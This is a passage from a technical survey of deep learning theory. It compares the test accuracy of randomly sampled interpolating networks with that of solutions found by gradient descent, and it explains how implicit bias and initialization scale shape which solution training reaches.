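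To save time, they divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows and ran a separate walk in each, letting neighbouring walks exchange weight settings where their windows overlapped. They considered only settings with at most five training errors. Each step still required testing a network on 10,000 images, and the longest run took 969 million steps per walk and 645 hours (almost 27 days).

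They applied this to three small convolutional networks with 75,958 to 151,862 weights, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images in ten classes. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images. For comparison, they trained the same networks with gradient descent on the full training set and with SGD, using BinaryConnect, a standard technique that lets these optimizers work with two-valued weights.

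### Whether the advantage fades

For the base network on MNIST, increasing the training set from 30 images to 600 raised the typical interpolator's accuracy from 28.5% to 75.0% and gradient descent's from 58.7% to 88.5%. The gap fell from 30.2 points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows.

A gap in percentage points is a poor measure of this, because it shrinks as both methods approach 100% accuracy. At 600 images, gradient descent misclassified only 11.5% of the test images. The table below adds the ratio of the error rates, calculated from the published accuracies.

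| Data | Network | Gap in points at 30, 300 and 600 images | Errors of random sampling relative to gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 1.7, 2.0, 2.2 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 1.6, 1.4, 1.9 |
| MNIST | Wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 1.7, 2.0, 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 1.7, 1.6, 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.2 |
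| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 1.7, 1.7, 1.6 |

By this measure, gradient descent's advantage grew on MNIST for all three networks and shrank on Fashion-MNIST for all three. Part of the decline on Fashion-MNIST happened because gradient descent stopped improving while typical solutions got better. Between 300 and 600 images, gradient descent's accuracy went from 76.5% to 76.4% with the base network and from 72.8% to 71.0% with the deeper one.

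The results for SGD are mixed too. Its error ratio for the base network on MNIST fell from 1.6 to 1.4, but it rose for the wider network. Across both optimizers, five of the twelve ratios were higher at 600 images than at 30, and seven were lower.

Measured in points, all twelve gaps shrank from 30 to 300 images, but four of them grew from 300 to 600. Three of these increases were about one point or less, well within the variation between training runs. The largest, from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper network on MNIST, was also no larger than that variation. So the data show a clear drop in the gap up to 300 images and no reliable trend after that.

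In all twelve comparisons, the optimizer had a higher test accuracy with 300 training images than random sampling had with 600. In these networks, the implicit bias of gradient training therefore raised accuracy more than doubling the training set did for random sampling. The typical interpolator at 600 images still had an accuracy between 66% and 77% on tasks where guessing gives 10%, and that accuracy came from the architecture and the data alone.

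### Typical solutions that outperform SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained the opposite result in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They estimated volumes with molecular dynamics, a method for simulating the motion of atoms. They treated each weight as a particle's position and the training loss as the energy, so the gradient of the loss acts as a force. A version of the Wang–Landau correction kept the simulation from staying in the most common states, and limits on the size of the weights kept the total volume finite. The "entropy" in the title is the physicists' term for the logarithm of the volume.

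Across four machine-learning tasks, the solutions with the most volume generally did at least as well as SGD's at the same training loss. On MNIST, typical solutions had a test accuracy of about 76%, against 68% for SGD. This advantage faded as the networks became wider.

Pakman and colleagues suggest that training set size explains why their results differ from those of Peleg and Hein, who used at most a few dozen images in most of their experiments. But Yang and colleagues used only 250 images in their MNIST experiment, and Pakman and colleagues used 300 in their middle setting, where gradient training beat the typical interpolator by 6 to 17 points. So something other than the amount of data must contribute to the difference.

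Network size is one possible explanation. The MNIST network of Yang and colleagues had 362 weights, or about 1.4 per training image, while the base network of Pakman and colleagues had 253 per image. Peleg and Hein found that SGD improves with width and random sampling does not, so random sampling should compare best in narrow networks. The advantage fades as width increases, which fits this explanation. The results of Pakman and colleagues give weaker support, with a larger gap for the wider network than for the base network in eight of twelve comparisons.

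The studies also use different definitions of a typical solution. Pakman and colleagues counted every setting with zero training error, whatever its margins. Yang and colleagues compared solutions at the same low training loss, with limits on the weights. A network with limited weights cannot lower its loss just by scaling them up, so it has to classify the training images with comparatively large margins. Sampling at random from such networks therefore already favors large margins to some extent, which SGD would otherwise have to do. This resembles the loss bins of Chiang and colleagues and could make typical solutions look better than they would under guess and check. None of the five studies tests this explanation directly.

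Typical solutions and trained ones may also differ even when their test accuracy is equal. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) applied the same kind of volume estimate to modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. After networks that had mastered the task also had to memorize noisy examples, the typical solutions kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of SGD, dropped to about 75%.

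### What the five studies show together

The training sets differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand, and only the two guess-and-check studies used the same method at the same scale.

| Study | Source of random solutions | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Guess and check | 2 to 32 | Similar accuracy at equal loss |
| Peleg and Hein | Guess and check | Mostly up to 32 | SGD better, 96.3% against 82.8% with 16 images |
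| Yang and colleagues | Molecular dynamics | 250 on MNIST | Typical solutions better, about 76% against 68% |
| Pakman and colleagues | Wang–Landau sampling | 30, 300 and 600 | Gradient training better, by 5 to 30 points |
| Mingard and colleagues | Gaussian process | 301 to 45,000, mostly 10,000 | Nearly equal, 1.61% error against 1.88% for SGD |

With a few dozen examples or fewer, properly initialized SGD does clearly better than random sampling. If the volume hypothesis means that the optimizer is secondary, it fails at these sample sizes. With a few hundred examples, the outcome depends on network size and on whether the comparison holds training loss fixed. The evidence that the two perform almost equally on clean data at 10,000 examples comes from a single method, which applies to very wide networks and binary classification.

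The argument from rarity requires only that bad solutions become rare and that SGD does not strongly favour them. On MNIST, the typical accuracy rises from 28.5% to 75.0%, which supports the first requirement if "bad" means, for example, an accuracy below 50%. If it means an accuracy below 85%, typical interpolators are still bad at 600 images, and SGD's success depends on its own bias.

Most of the evidence on the second requirement is favourable, because SGD was usually better than random sampling or close to it. The exception is the MNIST result of Yang and colleagues, in which SGD regularly ended eight points below the typical accuracy. In the networks that Pakman and colleagues measured, the number of solutions falls steeply away from the typical accuracy. If the same is true here, SGD is strongly biased towards the worse solutions. The network was very small, and 68% accuracy is still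 far above chance, but the result shows that a harmful bias can occur without anyone deliberately causing it.

No experiment in this group estimates the volume of solutions for a large network with continuous weights and tens of thousands of images in many classes. Longer computations are unlikely to produce such an estimate soon, since 600 images already took weeks. In simplified models, however, researchers such as Alexander and colleagues can prove how guess and check compares with gradient descent.

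## Where the comparison can be proved

Guess and check becomes impractical with more than a few dozen images, but mathematicians can work out what it would find in two simple models. One is the linear classifier, a network without hidden layers. The other is matrix factorization, in which a product of weight matrices reconstructs an unknown matrix from a few measurements. In some cases of both models, almost every solution that fits the data is poor, but gradient descent finds a good one.

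### The claim that good classifiers are abundant

A linear classifier multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so the uniform measure on a sphere is again the natural way to define volume. Each training example rules out the half of the sphere that would give it the wrong sign. The interpolating solutions are the directions that remain, and some almost always do when there are fewer than $d$ examples.

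Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, measured how the test error varies across these solutions. Instead of guess and check, they used an algorithm called LIN-ESS. It starts from a weight vector $w_0$ that fits the training data, draws a random Gaussian vector $v$ and considers the ellipse

$$w(\theta) = w_0\cos\theta + v\sin\theta$$

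Each training example allows exactly half of this ellipse, and a short calculation gives the two ends of that half. The algorithm then picks a random angle from the part that all the examples allow, so it never has to reject a draw. After enough steps, its solutions are spread evenly over all the directions that fit the training data. Theisen and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 solutions, then kept every tenth one until they had 10,000 for each training set.

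Each image had 784 pixels, and every training set had fewer than 784 images. With 350 training images of handwritten 0s and 1s, nearly all the solutions classified at least 95% of 5,000 test images correctly. With 350 training images of shirts and trousers, about 60% of the solutions reached 95% accuracy and nearly all reached 92%. The typical error was much higher when the task was to tell T-shirts from shirts.

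Theisen and colleagues also found bad solutions by running gradient descent on the 350 real training examples plus as many as 433 artificial ones, built from the training inputs with their labels reversed. The resulting classifiers fitted all the real training images but misclassified nearly every test image. Random sampling never found a solution nearly as bad.

In further tests with artificial data, they raised the number of inputs to 1,000 while keeping the ratio of examples to inputs fixed. As the number of inputs grew, the solutions' errors clustered more tightly around a single value. The same happened with images when they replaced the pixels with a growing number of random features. They conjectured that each ratio of examples to inputs has a typical error that almost all interpolating solutions share.

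"Abundant" here means that most solutions are far better than the worst one. Theisen and colleagues did not compare the typical solution with the one that ordinary training finds, which is the comparison that matters for judging the role of gradient descent.

### The share of solutions at each level of accuracy

Chen and El Alaoui proved much of this conjecture in 2026 for two kinds of artificial data, and they made the comparison with training. In the simpler case, the two classes are clouds of points in $d$ dimensions with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every direction. Their centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of $\sqrt\lambda$ from it, where $\lambda$ is the signal strength. The line through the centres gives the true direction, which is the best possible weight vector. In the other case, the inputs are pure noise and the labels depend on them only with some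 probability.

The overlap $c$ of a classifier is the cosine of the angle between its weight vector and the true direction. An overlap of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the classifier has learned nothing. For the two clouds, the true error is

$$E = \Phi(-\sqrt{\lambda}\,c)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. With $\lambda = 1$, the error falls from 50% at $c = 0$ to 15.9% at $c = 1$.

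Let $n$ and $d$ grow together so that the ratio $\alpha = n/d$ stays fixed. If $\alpha$ is small enough, Chen and El Alaoui prove that

$$\text{share of solutions with overlap near } c \;\approx\; e^{-d\,[F(c_*) - F(c)]}$$

where $F$ is a fixed function with a single peak at $c_*$. Mathematicians call this a large-deviation principle. It gives the exponential rate at which solutions become rarer as their overlap moves away from the typical value $c_*$. All but an exponentially small fraction of the solutions therefore have nearly the same overlap, and so the same error.

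The theorem applies to almost every individual training set, with a probability of failure exponentially small in $d$. This is an advantage over the bound of Martinetz and Martinetz, which compares volumes averaged over training sets and needs an extra condition to apply to the share of bad solutions.

When $\alpha$ is small, the main terms of $F$ are

$$F(c) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-c^2) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,(\sqrt\lambda + G)}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right)$$

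where $G$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The first term measures how few directions have overlap $c$, and it pulls the peak towards zero. The second measures how well such directions fit the training examples, and it pulls the peak towards the true direction. But the second term is multiplied by $\alpha$, so with few examples per input the first one dominates. The full formula also accounts for how much two random solutions resemble each other.

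For small $\alpha$, the typical overlap is roughly $0.8\,\alpha\sqrt\lambda$. With 3,000 inputs, 300 training examples and $\lambda = 1$, the exact equations give an overlap of about 0.07. A typical solution therefore misclassifies about 47% of new examples, even though it makes no mistakes on the training set.

The reason is that 300 examples leave 2,700 of the 3,000 dimensions unconstrained. A weight vector's components in those dimensions don't affect its training predictions, and in a random solution they are random noise. Removing the noise leaves the training predictions unchanged, raises the overlap to $c_*/\sqrt\alpha$, or about 0.23, and lowers the error to about 41%. By Chen and El Alaoui's formula, fewer than one solution in $10^{17}$ has an overlap that high.

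Gradient descent never adds this noise if it starts from zero, because each update is a combination of training inputs. Among the remaining solutions, it favours those with a large margin, which can improve the result further.

### Gradient descent against the typical solution

Chen and El Alaoui tested this with simulations in 3,000 dimensions at signal strength 1. They varied $\alpha$ between 0.01 and about 1 and ran 20 trials with fresh data for each value. Gradient descent minimized the logistic loss with a step size of 1.5, for at most 500 steps. In every run they checked that the final classifier fitted all the training examples.

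For both kinds of data and at every ratio tested, gradient descent found solutions that performed clearly better than the level calculated for a typical solution. Solutions that much better than typical make up an exponentially small share of the total.

A second method, which Chen and El Alaoui call a linear program, also did well. It flips the sign of every input in the negative class, averages all the inputs, and looks for the direction that agrees best with that average while still fitting each example.

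Their theorem describes only random solutions, so the evidence for gradient descent's advantage comes from the simulations. The linear program's advantage is partly proved. Earlier work on the second kind of data showed that the program's overlap grows like $\sqrt\alpha$, whereas the typical overlap grows no faster than $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, these are 0.1 and 0.01, up to constants. But the earlier result is for a very lenient definition of fitting, which lets training examples lie a set distance on the wrong side of the boundary.

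### Why the earlier claim needed a stronger signal

Theisen and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for their claim, based on a simplifying assumption. Reverse the sign of every input in the negative class and scale all inputs to length 1. The assumption is that every pair of examples then has the same correlation $\rho$. Under this assumption, the typical error is

$$E_* = \frac{1-\rho}{n\rho}$$

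which falls towards zero as the training set grows.

Two clouds of points satisfy the assumption only if they are very far apart. Chen and El Alaoui point out that the distance between the centres would have to grow with the number of dimensions for the correlations between examples to be equal enough. The average correlation between two examples is $\lambda/(d+\lambda)$. In their simulation, this is about 0.0003, while random variation between pairs is around 0.018, some 55 times as large, so the correlations are far from equal.

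Putting the average correlation into the formula for $E_*$ gives $1/(\alpha\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the predicted error rate is 1,000%, which is impossible. With $\lambda = 25$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the prediction is 8%, which is close to the 6% that Chen and El Alaoui's equations give.

The following table uses their equations for the two clouds. Averaging the labelled inputs is the best use of the data in this model, and it gives an overlap of $\sqrt{\alpha\lambda/(1+\alpha\lambda)}$. The last column shows the resulting error.

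| Signal strength $\lambda$ | Examples per input $\alpha$ | Typical overlap | Typical error | Lowest error the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 47% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 39% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 40% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 24% | 5% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 6% | below 0.0001% |

The theorem does not specify how small $\alpha$ must be, so the values at 0.5 may lie outside its range. However, Chen and El Alaoui use the same equations up to a ratio of 1.

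In the last row, a typical solution is right 94% of the time, so good classifiers look abundant. The two papers are therefore consistent when the signal is strong, as Chen and El Alaoui note. Handwritten 0s and 1s probably have a strong signal, because they differ in many pixels at once. But even in the last row, the typical solution makes at least 60,000 times as many errors as the best use of the same data would. A task can therefore have many solutions that are good by everyday standards but almost none as good as the one a sensible training method would find.

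### Too few examples for the crossover

At first sight, these results contradict the theorem that the share of bad solutions shrinks exponentially. The explanation is the tiny share $g$ of good linear classifiers, which delays the crossover. The fraction of all directions with an overlap above $c$ is roughly

$$(1-c^2)^{d/2}$$

so $\log(1/g)$ is about $-\tfrac{d}{2}\log(1-c^2)$ and grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

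In the simulation with 3,000 inputs and $\lambda = 1$, the lowest possible error is 15.9%. If a solution is called bad when its error is more than 20 percentage points above that, the theorem counts a weight setting as good when its error is within ten points of the minimum, which requires an overlap of about 0.65. Only about one direction in $10^{353}$ has that much overlap, so $\log(1/g)$ is about 814. The bound begins to rule out bad solutions at around 8,100 examples, or 2.7 per input. Chen and El Alaoui's simulations used at most about one example per input.

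Both theorems can be true because they describe different limits. Martinetz and Martinetz keep the classifier fixed and add examples, so the bad share eventually shrinks. Chen and El Alaoui increase the number of inputs and the number of examples together. If the ratio of examples to inputs stays well below the crossover, the bad share approaches 100% exponentially fast.

The same explanation fits a theorem by Harel and colleagues, which shows that random solutions generalize well when a small teacher network exists. Chen and El Alaoui observe that this theorem requires the number of examples to grow roughly as the square of the number of weights in the teacher. For a linear classifier, that would be $d^2$ examples, far beyond the ratios in their own theorem.

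As $\alpha$ rises, the set of solutions shrinks and gradient descent's advantage fades, much as it did between 30 and 300 training images in the networks of Pakman and colleagues. But the number of examples per weight means something different in a network. With 600 images, their base network had 127 weights per example, yet its typical solutions were far better than chance. Unlike a linear classifier, which has only one direction for each rule, a network has many weight settings that compute the same function, so good settings can be much more common than the number of weights suggests. Clear differences between the images may also have made the typical solutions better.

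### Matrix factorization and width

The second model has more than one layer of weights, which makes it closer to a real network. The task is to recover an unknown matrix $W^*$ from $n$ measurements. Each measurement is a sum of the entries of $W^*$, each multiplied by a known coefficient. A matrix with five rows and five columns has 25 entries, so 15 measurements leave ten dimensions undetermined. Recovery is possible only if the matrix has a simple structure. For example, if it has rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row, and nine numbers are enough to specify it.

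The learner writes its guess as a product of $L$ weight matrices,

$$W = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots W_1)\cdots)$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function applied to each entry, or nothing at all in the linear case. The depth is $L$, and the width $k$ is the size of the inner matrices. Alexander and colleagues always make $k$ large enough for the product to equal any matrix, so the architecture doesn't force a low rank. They measure success only on measurements that are orthogonal to the training ones, which means only on what the data leave undetermined.

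Their first theorem says that random sampling becomes useless as the width grows. Let "fits" mean that the training loss is below a fixed threshold and "good" mean that the loss on the undetermined part is below another. Then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{fits}) - P(\text{good}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty$$

so a random solution that fits the data does no better on the undetermined part than a random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{k}$.

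The proof relies on the measurements being independent. In a linear product of two matrices, each entry of $W$ is a sum of $k$ random terms, so for large $k$ it is nearly Gaussian. Two entries in the same row share some factors, but their correlation is zero because the weights have random signs, which makes positive and negative contributions cancel. Gaussian variables with zero correlation are independent, so a very wide product looks like a matrix of independent noise. Orthogonal measurements of such a matrix are also independent, so matching the 15 training measurements gives no information about the other ten dimensions.

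In a narrow product, the entries still depend on each other. In a rank-one 2×2 matrix, for instance, three non-zero entries determine the fourth. The cancellation also works with activation functions that treat positive and negative values symmetrically, such as tanh, but not with ReLU, whose outputs are never negative.

Gradient descent succeeds in the same model, at least when the model has two linear layers. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues for measurements that approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. With such measurements, gradient descent comes close to the correct matrix with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the width $k$ grows. But the starting weights must be tiny, with a variance of at most about $k^{-27/2}$, which is around $10^{-27}$ for a width of 100.

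Alexander and colleagues checked the result on five-by-five matrices, with 15 measurements and eight trials per setting. In each trial they drew 100 million random sets of weights. As the width increased, random sampling fell to chance level with linear, tanh and Leaky ReLU activations. Gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh activations, and somewhat worse with Leaky ReLU. They couldn't test ordinary ReLU because it set so many entries to zero that too few draws fitted the data.

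The definition of fitting in this experiment was loose. The threshold for the training loss was 0.02, and a matrix of zeros would have a loss of about 0.04, so a random draw only had to remove about half of the error to count as a fit. The theorem holds for any fixed threshold, so the loose definition doesn't undermine the limit, but the measured curves are weak evidence about solutions that fit the data closely.

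### Depth has the opposite effect

Alexander and colleagues also prove that, if the correct matrix has rank one, random sampling becomes nearly perfect as the depth $L$ grows. For a linear product with Gaussian weights, scaled so that the product has size 1, a draw that fits the data has a large error on the part of the matrix that the data leave undetermined with probability at most a constant divided by $L$.

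The proof has three steps.

1. A product of many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. Each layer multiplies the gap between the strongest direction and the second strongest by some average factor. If that factor were 1.5, the ratio would be about 58 after ten layers and about 190,000 after thirty. A deep product is therefore almost exactly a rank-one matrix.
2. The correct matrix has rank one too, so its difference from the product has a rank of about two at most. The measurements preserve the size of such matrices, so a small training loss means that the whole difference is small.
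3. All rank-one matrices of size 1 are equally likely, and a limited number of small regions covers them all. The chance of landing near the correct matrix therefore does not vanish as the depth grows, and conditioning on a good fit cannot spoil the first step.

This is a provable version of the preference for simple functions described earlier. Deep products of random matrices tend toward rank one, and the theorem assumes that the correct matrix has rank one. In experiments with up to ten layers of width five, random sampling approached the performance of gradient descent as depth increased. The same happened when the correct matrix had rank two and 22 measurements were available.

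In the earlier image experiments, by contrast, extra layers made random sampling worse or had mixed effects. The depth theorem does not directly apply to those experiments because their networks had nonlinear layers and their targets had no simple equivalent of rank.

### Limits of the matrix results

Alexander and colleagues list several limits of their results. The guarantee for gradient descent covers only two linear layers, so the evidence that it succeeds with other activations and depths is experimental. The width and depth theorems contain unknown constants and are informative only when the width or the depth is large enough. The width theorem excludes ReLU. The depth theorem requires linear layers, a correct matrix of rank one and suitable measurements. Unlike the width theorem, it also assumes that the product is rescaled to a fixed size, although an experiment without rescaling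 gave a similar result.

The width theorem is also limited because it fixes the threshold for fitting before letting the width grow. At any given width, a much stricter threshold might still produce good solutions. Alexander and colleagues rule this out only in a special case with two linear layers, a square matrix and a correct answer of zero.

The constants in the width theorem also depend on depth, and those in the depth theorem on width, so neither theorem covers the case where both grow together, as they have in practice. Both theorems also keep the number of measurements fixed, so they don't show how much extra data would make random sampling work in a wide model.

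### An exponential bias towards good solutions

In the linear model, gradient descent's preference for good solutions is exponentially strong in the number of inputs. In wide matrix factorization, its strength depends on how many dimensions the data leave undetermined. The five-by-five case has ten such dimensions, and a solution counts as good if its average squared error in them is below 0.01, a quarter of the error of a matrix of zeros. If the entries are independent noise, about one in 400,000 random draws that fit the data is good. A ten-by-ten matrix with 60 measurements has 40 undetermined dimensions, and with an equivalent threshold the fraction falls to about one in $10^{25}$. An optimizer that succeeds reliably in both cases must have a bias toward good solutions that grows exponentially with the number of undetermined dimensions.

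In both models, the bias leads to good solutions because the correct answers have the properties that gradient descent tends to produce. When the match is imperfect, the bias can make solutions worse. In the rank-two experiments, gradient descent did worse with many layers than with few, and Alexander and colleagues found that its solutions had a lower effective rank than the correct matrix. With only 22 measurements, a matrix that was too simple could still fit the data.

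## How the starting point decides which solution is reached

The previous section's explanations for gradient descent's success assumed that it starts from zero or tiny weights. This matters because training moves the weights only in directions that change the outputs on the training examples. Any part of the starting weights that the examples don't determine can remain unchanged in the final solution.

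### What linear regression keeps from the start

Take a linear model with weights $w$, inputs $x_i$ and numerical targets $y_i$, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

so every update, with a random batch or the full training set, moves $w$ within the span of the data, the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs. The part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to the span never changes, and with $d$ weights and $n$ examples that part has at least $d-n$ dimensions.

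Any two interpolating solutions give the same output on every training input, so they differ by a vector perpendicular to the span. Gradient descent therefore approaches the set of interpolating solutions at a right angle and ends at the one nearest to its starting point. When it starts from zero, this is the solution with the smallest norm, as in the cubic example in the background section.

A linear model with two weights and one training example illustrates how the starting point affects the solution. Let the input be (1, 2) and the target 5, so the solutions are the points where $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Gradient descent can move the weights only along the direction (1, 2). From (0, 0) it stops at (1, 2), and from (3, 0) it stops at (3.4, 0.8). Both solutions fit the example exactly. For a new input (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the training input, the first solution predicts 0 and the second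 predicts 6. The prediction of 6 comes from the starting weights (3, 0), which already gave it before training, rather than from the data.

Suppose the initial weights in linear regression come from a Gaussian with the same width in every direction. Gradient descent then returns the minimum-norm solution plus the perpendicular part of the random start. Drawing weights from the same Gaussian and keeping only those that fit the data gives exactly the same distribution of solutions. SGD from a random start is therefore equivalent to the random sampling in the volume hypothesis, provided the volume is defined by the distribution of the initial weights. SGD has an advantage over random sampling only when it starts closer to zero than weights drawn from the distribution that defines the volume.

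### Logistic loss forgets the start slowly

Classifiers usually minimize the logistic loss, which never reaches zero. If a linear classifier fits all the training examples, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, concludes that only the direction of the weights can converge.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out that direction. After $t$ steps with a small enough learning rate, the weights are

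$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with $y_i\, \hat w \cdot x_i \ge 1$ for every example. This vector points in the direction with the largest margin. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset, so its effect on the direction eventually disappears, and the effect of the starting point disappears with it.

Training reaches the maximum margin because the loss on an example falls exponentially as its output grows. Once the weights are large, the examples closest to the boundary contribute almost all of the gradient. Each update then adds a combination of these examples to the weights, and the resulting direction keeps the closest examples as far from the boundary as possible.

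The effect of the starting point fades very slowly, however. The gradient is again a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the part of the starting weights perpendicular to those inputs does not change, while the rest of the weights grow like $\log t$. Suppose this perpendicular part has length 10 and $\hat w$ has length 1. Ignoring the other bounded terms, the weights point about 36 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction after a million steps and 20 degrees away after a trillion. In general, halving the remaining distance requires squaring the number of steps.

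Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 400 and pass 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. The loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18 over the same period, because larger weights increase the confidence of the network's remaining wrong predictions.

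Convergence to the maximum margin is slow, but a linear classifier can generalize well much earlier. Vardi describes a result by Shamir showing that by then the classifier has a large enough margin on most of its training examples. The theorem is also specific to the loss and the optimizer. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that losses with heavier tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not reached that direction after two million passes. According to follow-up work they cite, Adagrad's limit can depend on the starting point and the learning rate.

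Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Their normalized margin is

$$\bar\gamma(w) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i f_w(x_i)}{\lVert w \rVert^L}$$

Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. In the limit, the direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin. These conditions are similar to having zero slope in ordinary calculus, and Vardi points out that they do not guarantee even a local maximum.

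Unlike a linear classifier, which has only one maximum-margin direction, a network can have many directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximum margin. The theorem applies to every starting point that reaches a low loss, but it doesn't imply that they all lead to the same solution. It also gives little information about the margin after a realistic amount of training. On MNIST, Lyu and Li found a normalized margin of only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes at a constant learning rate. With a schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the training loss was below $10^{-800}$.

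### The size of the initial weights

The size of the starting weights can change the result even when the network computes the same function at the start. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, demonstrated this with a diagonal linear network, which has two weights, $u_i$ and $v_i$, for each input:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (u_i^2 - v_i^2)\, x_i$$

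This is still a linear function of the input, with coefficients $\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$. All the weights start at the same value $\alpha$, so the coefficients start at zero whatever $\alpha$ is.

The gradient with respect to each weight is proportional to the weight itself, so training multiplies the weights by growing or shrinking factors. For squared loss and infinitely small steps, the final coefficients are

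$$\beta_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(s_i)$$

where the vector $s$ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The function $\sinh$ is almost a straight line near zero and grows exponentially further out. If $\alpha$ is large, small values of $s_i$ are enough to fit the data, and the coefficients are nearly proportional to $s_i$, as in ordinary linear regression. If $\alpha$ is small, the values of $s_i$ must be large, and the exponential growth makes the largest of them dominate.

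The earlier example, with input (1, 2) and target 5, gives the following solutions.

| Starting size $\alpha$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 |

With a large start, the network finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, (1, 2). With a small start, it approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values and ignores the first input. Woodworth and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of inputs and examples. For every $\alpha$, the network returns the interpolating solution that minimizes

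$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2 \sum_{i=1}^{d} q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}$$

The function $q$ behaves like $z^2/4$ for small $z$ and like $|z|\log|z|$ for large $z$. Changing $\alpha$ therefore moves the implicit bias smoothly from favoring a small sum of squares to favoring a small sum of absolute values.

A small sum of absolute values usually means that most coefficients are close to zero, which helps if only a few inputs matter. With $r$ relevant inputs out of $d$, the number of examples needed is proportional to $r\log d$ from a sufficiently small start and to $d$ from a large one. For 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, that is about 35 examples and 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. But the network above may need an exponentially small $\alpha$ to get the full benefit. In versions with three or more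 layers, a moderately small start is enough.

Similar behaviour occurs in larger networks. If the initial weights are large, a tiny relative change in them can change the output enough to fit the training data. The gradients of the output then hardly change during training, and the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients at the start. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. If the initial weights are small, they have to change a lot relative to their size, and the features change with them. This is called the rich regime, or feature learning.

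Width affects the boundary between the two. Woodworth and colleagues trained a product of two matrices with inner width $k$ to fill in the missing entries of a rank-one 10×10 matrix, given 60 of its entries. The initial weights were Gaussian with variance $\alpha^2$, and the behaviour changed where $\alpha^2 k$ was about 1. Gradient descent recovered the missing entries when $\alpha^2 k was well below this value, but left them at their random starting values when it was well above, as happens to the perpendicular part in linear regression. Wider models therefore need smaller starting weights to recover the missing entries, which agrees with the guarantee for matrix factorization in the previous section.

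The effect on real images is smaller but clear. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying a standard initialization by different factors and choosing the best learning rate for each. Every network fitted the training set perfectly. Test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, on fixed random features, gave 2.7%, so the networks with large initializations gained little from training their hidden layer.

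The standard initialization, with a factor of 1, was just outside the kernel regime in these experiments. Smaller initial weights can help generalization, but they slow training because the gradients almost vanish when all the weights are close to zero.

In a network without bias terms, the share of bad solutions does not depend on the scale of the weights, so it cannot explain these differences. Only the probability that SGD ends on a bad solution can vary. The implicit bias of SGD therefore depends on the starting point as well as the algorithm.

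### Why the start still matters with logistic loss

With logistic loss, the theory predicts that the size of the start stops mattering after infinitely long training. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, calculated how long that takes in diagonal networks with $D$ layers, using the closely related exponential loss. For large $\alpha$, the network leaves the kernel regime only when the training loss falls to about

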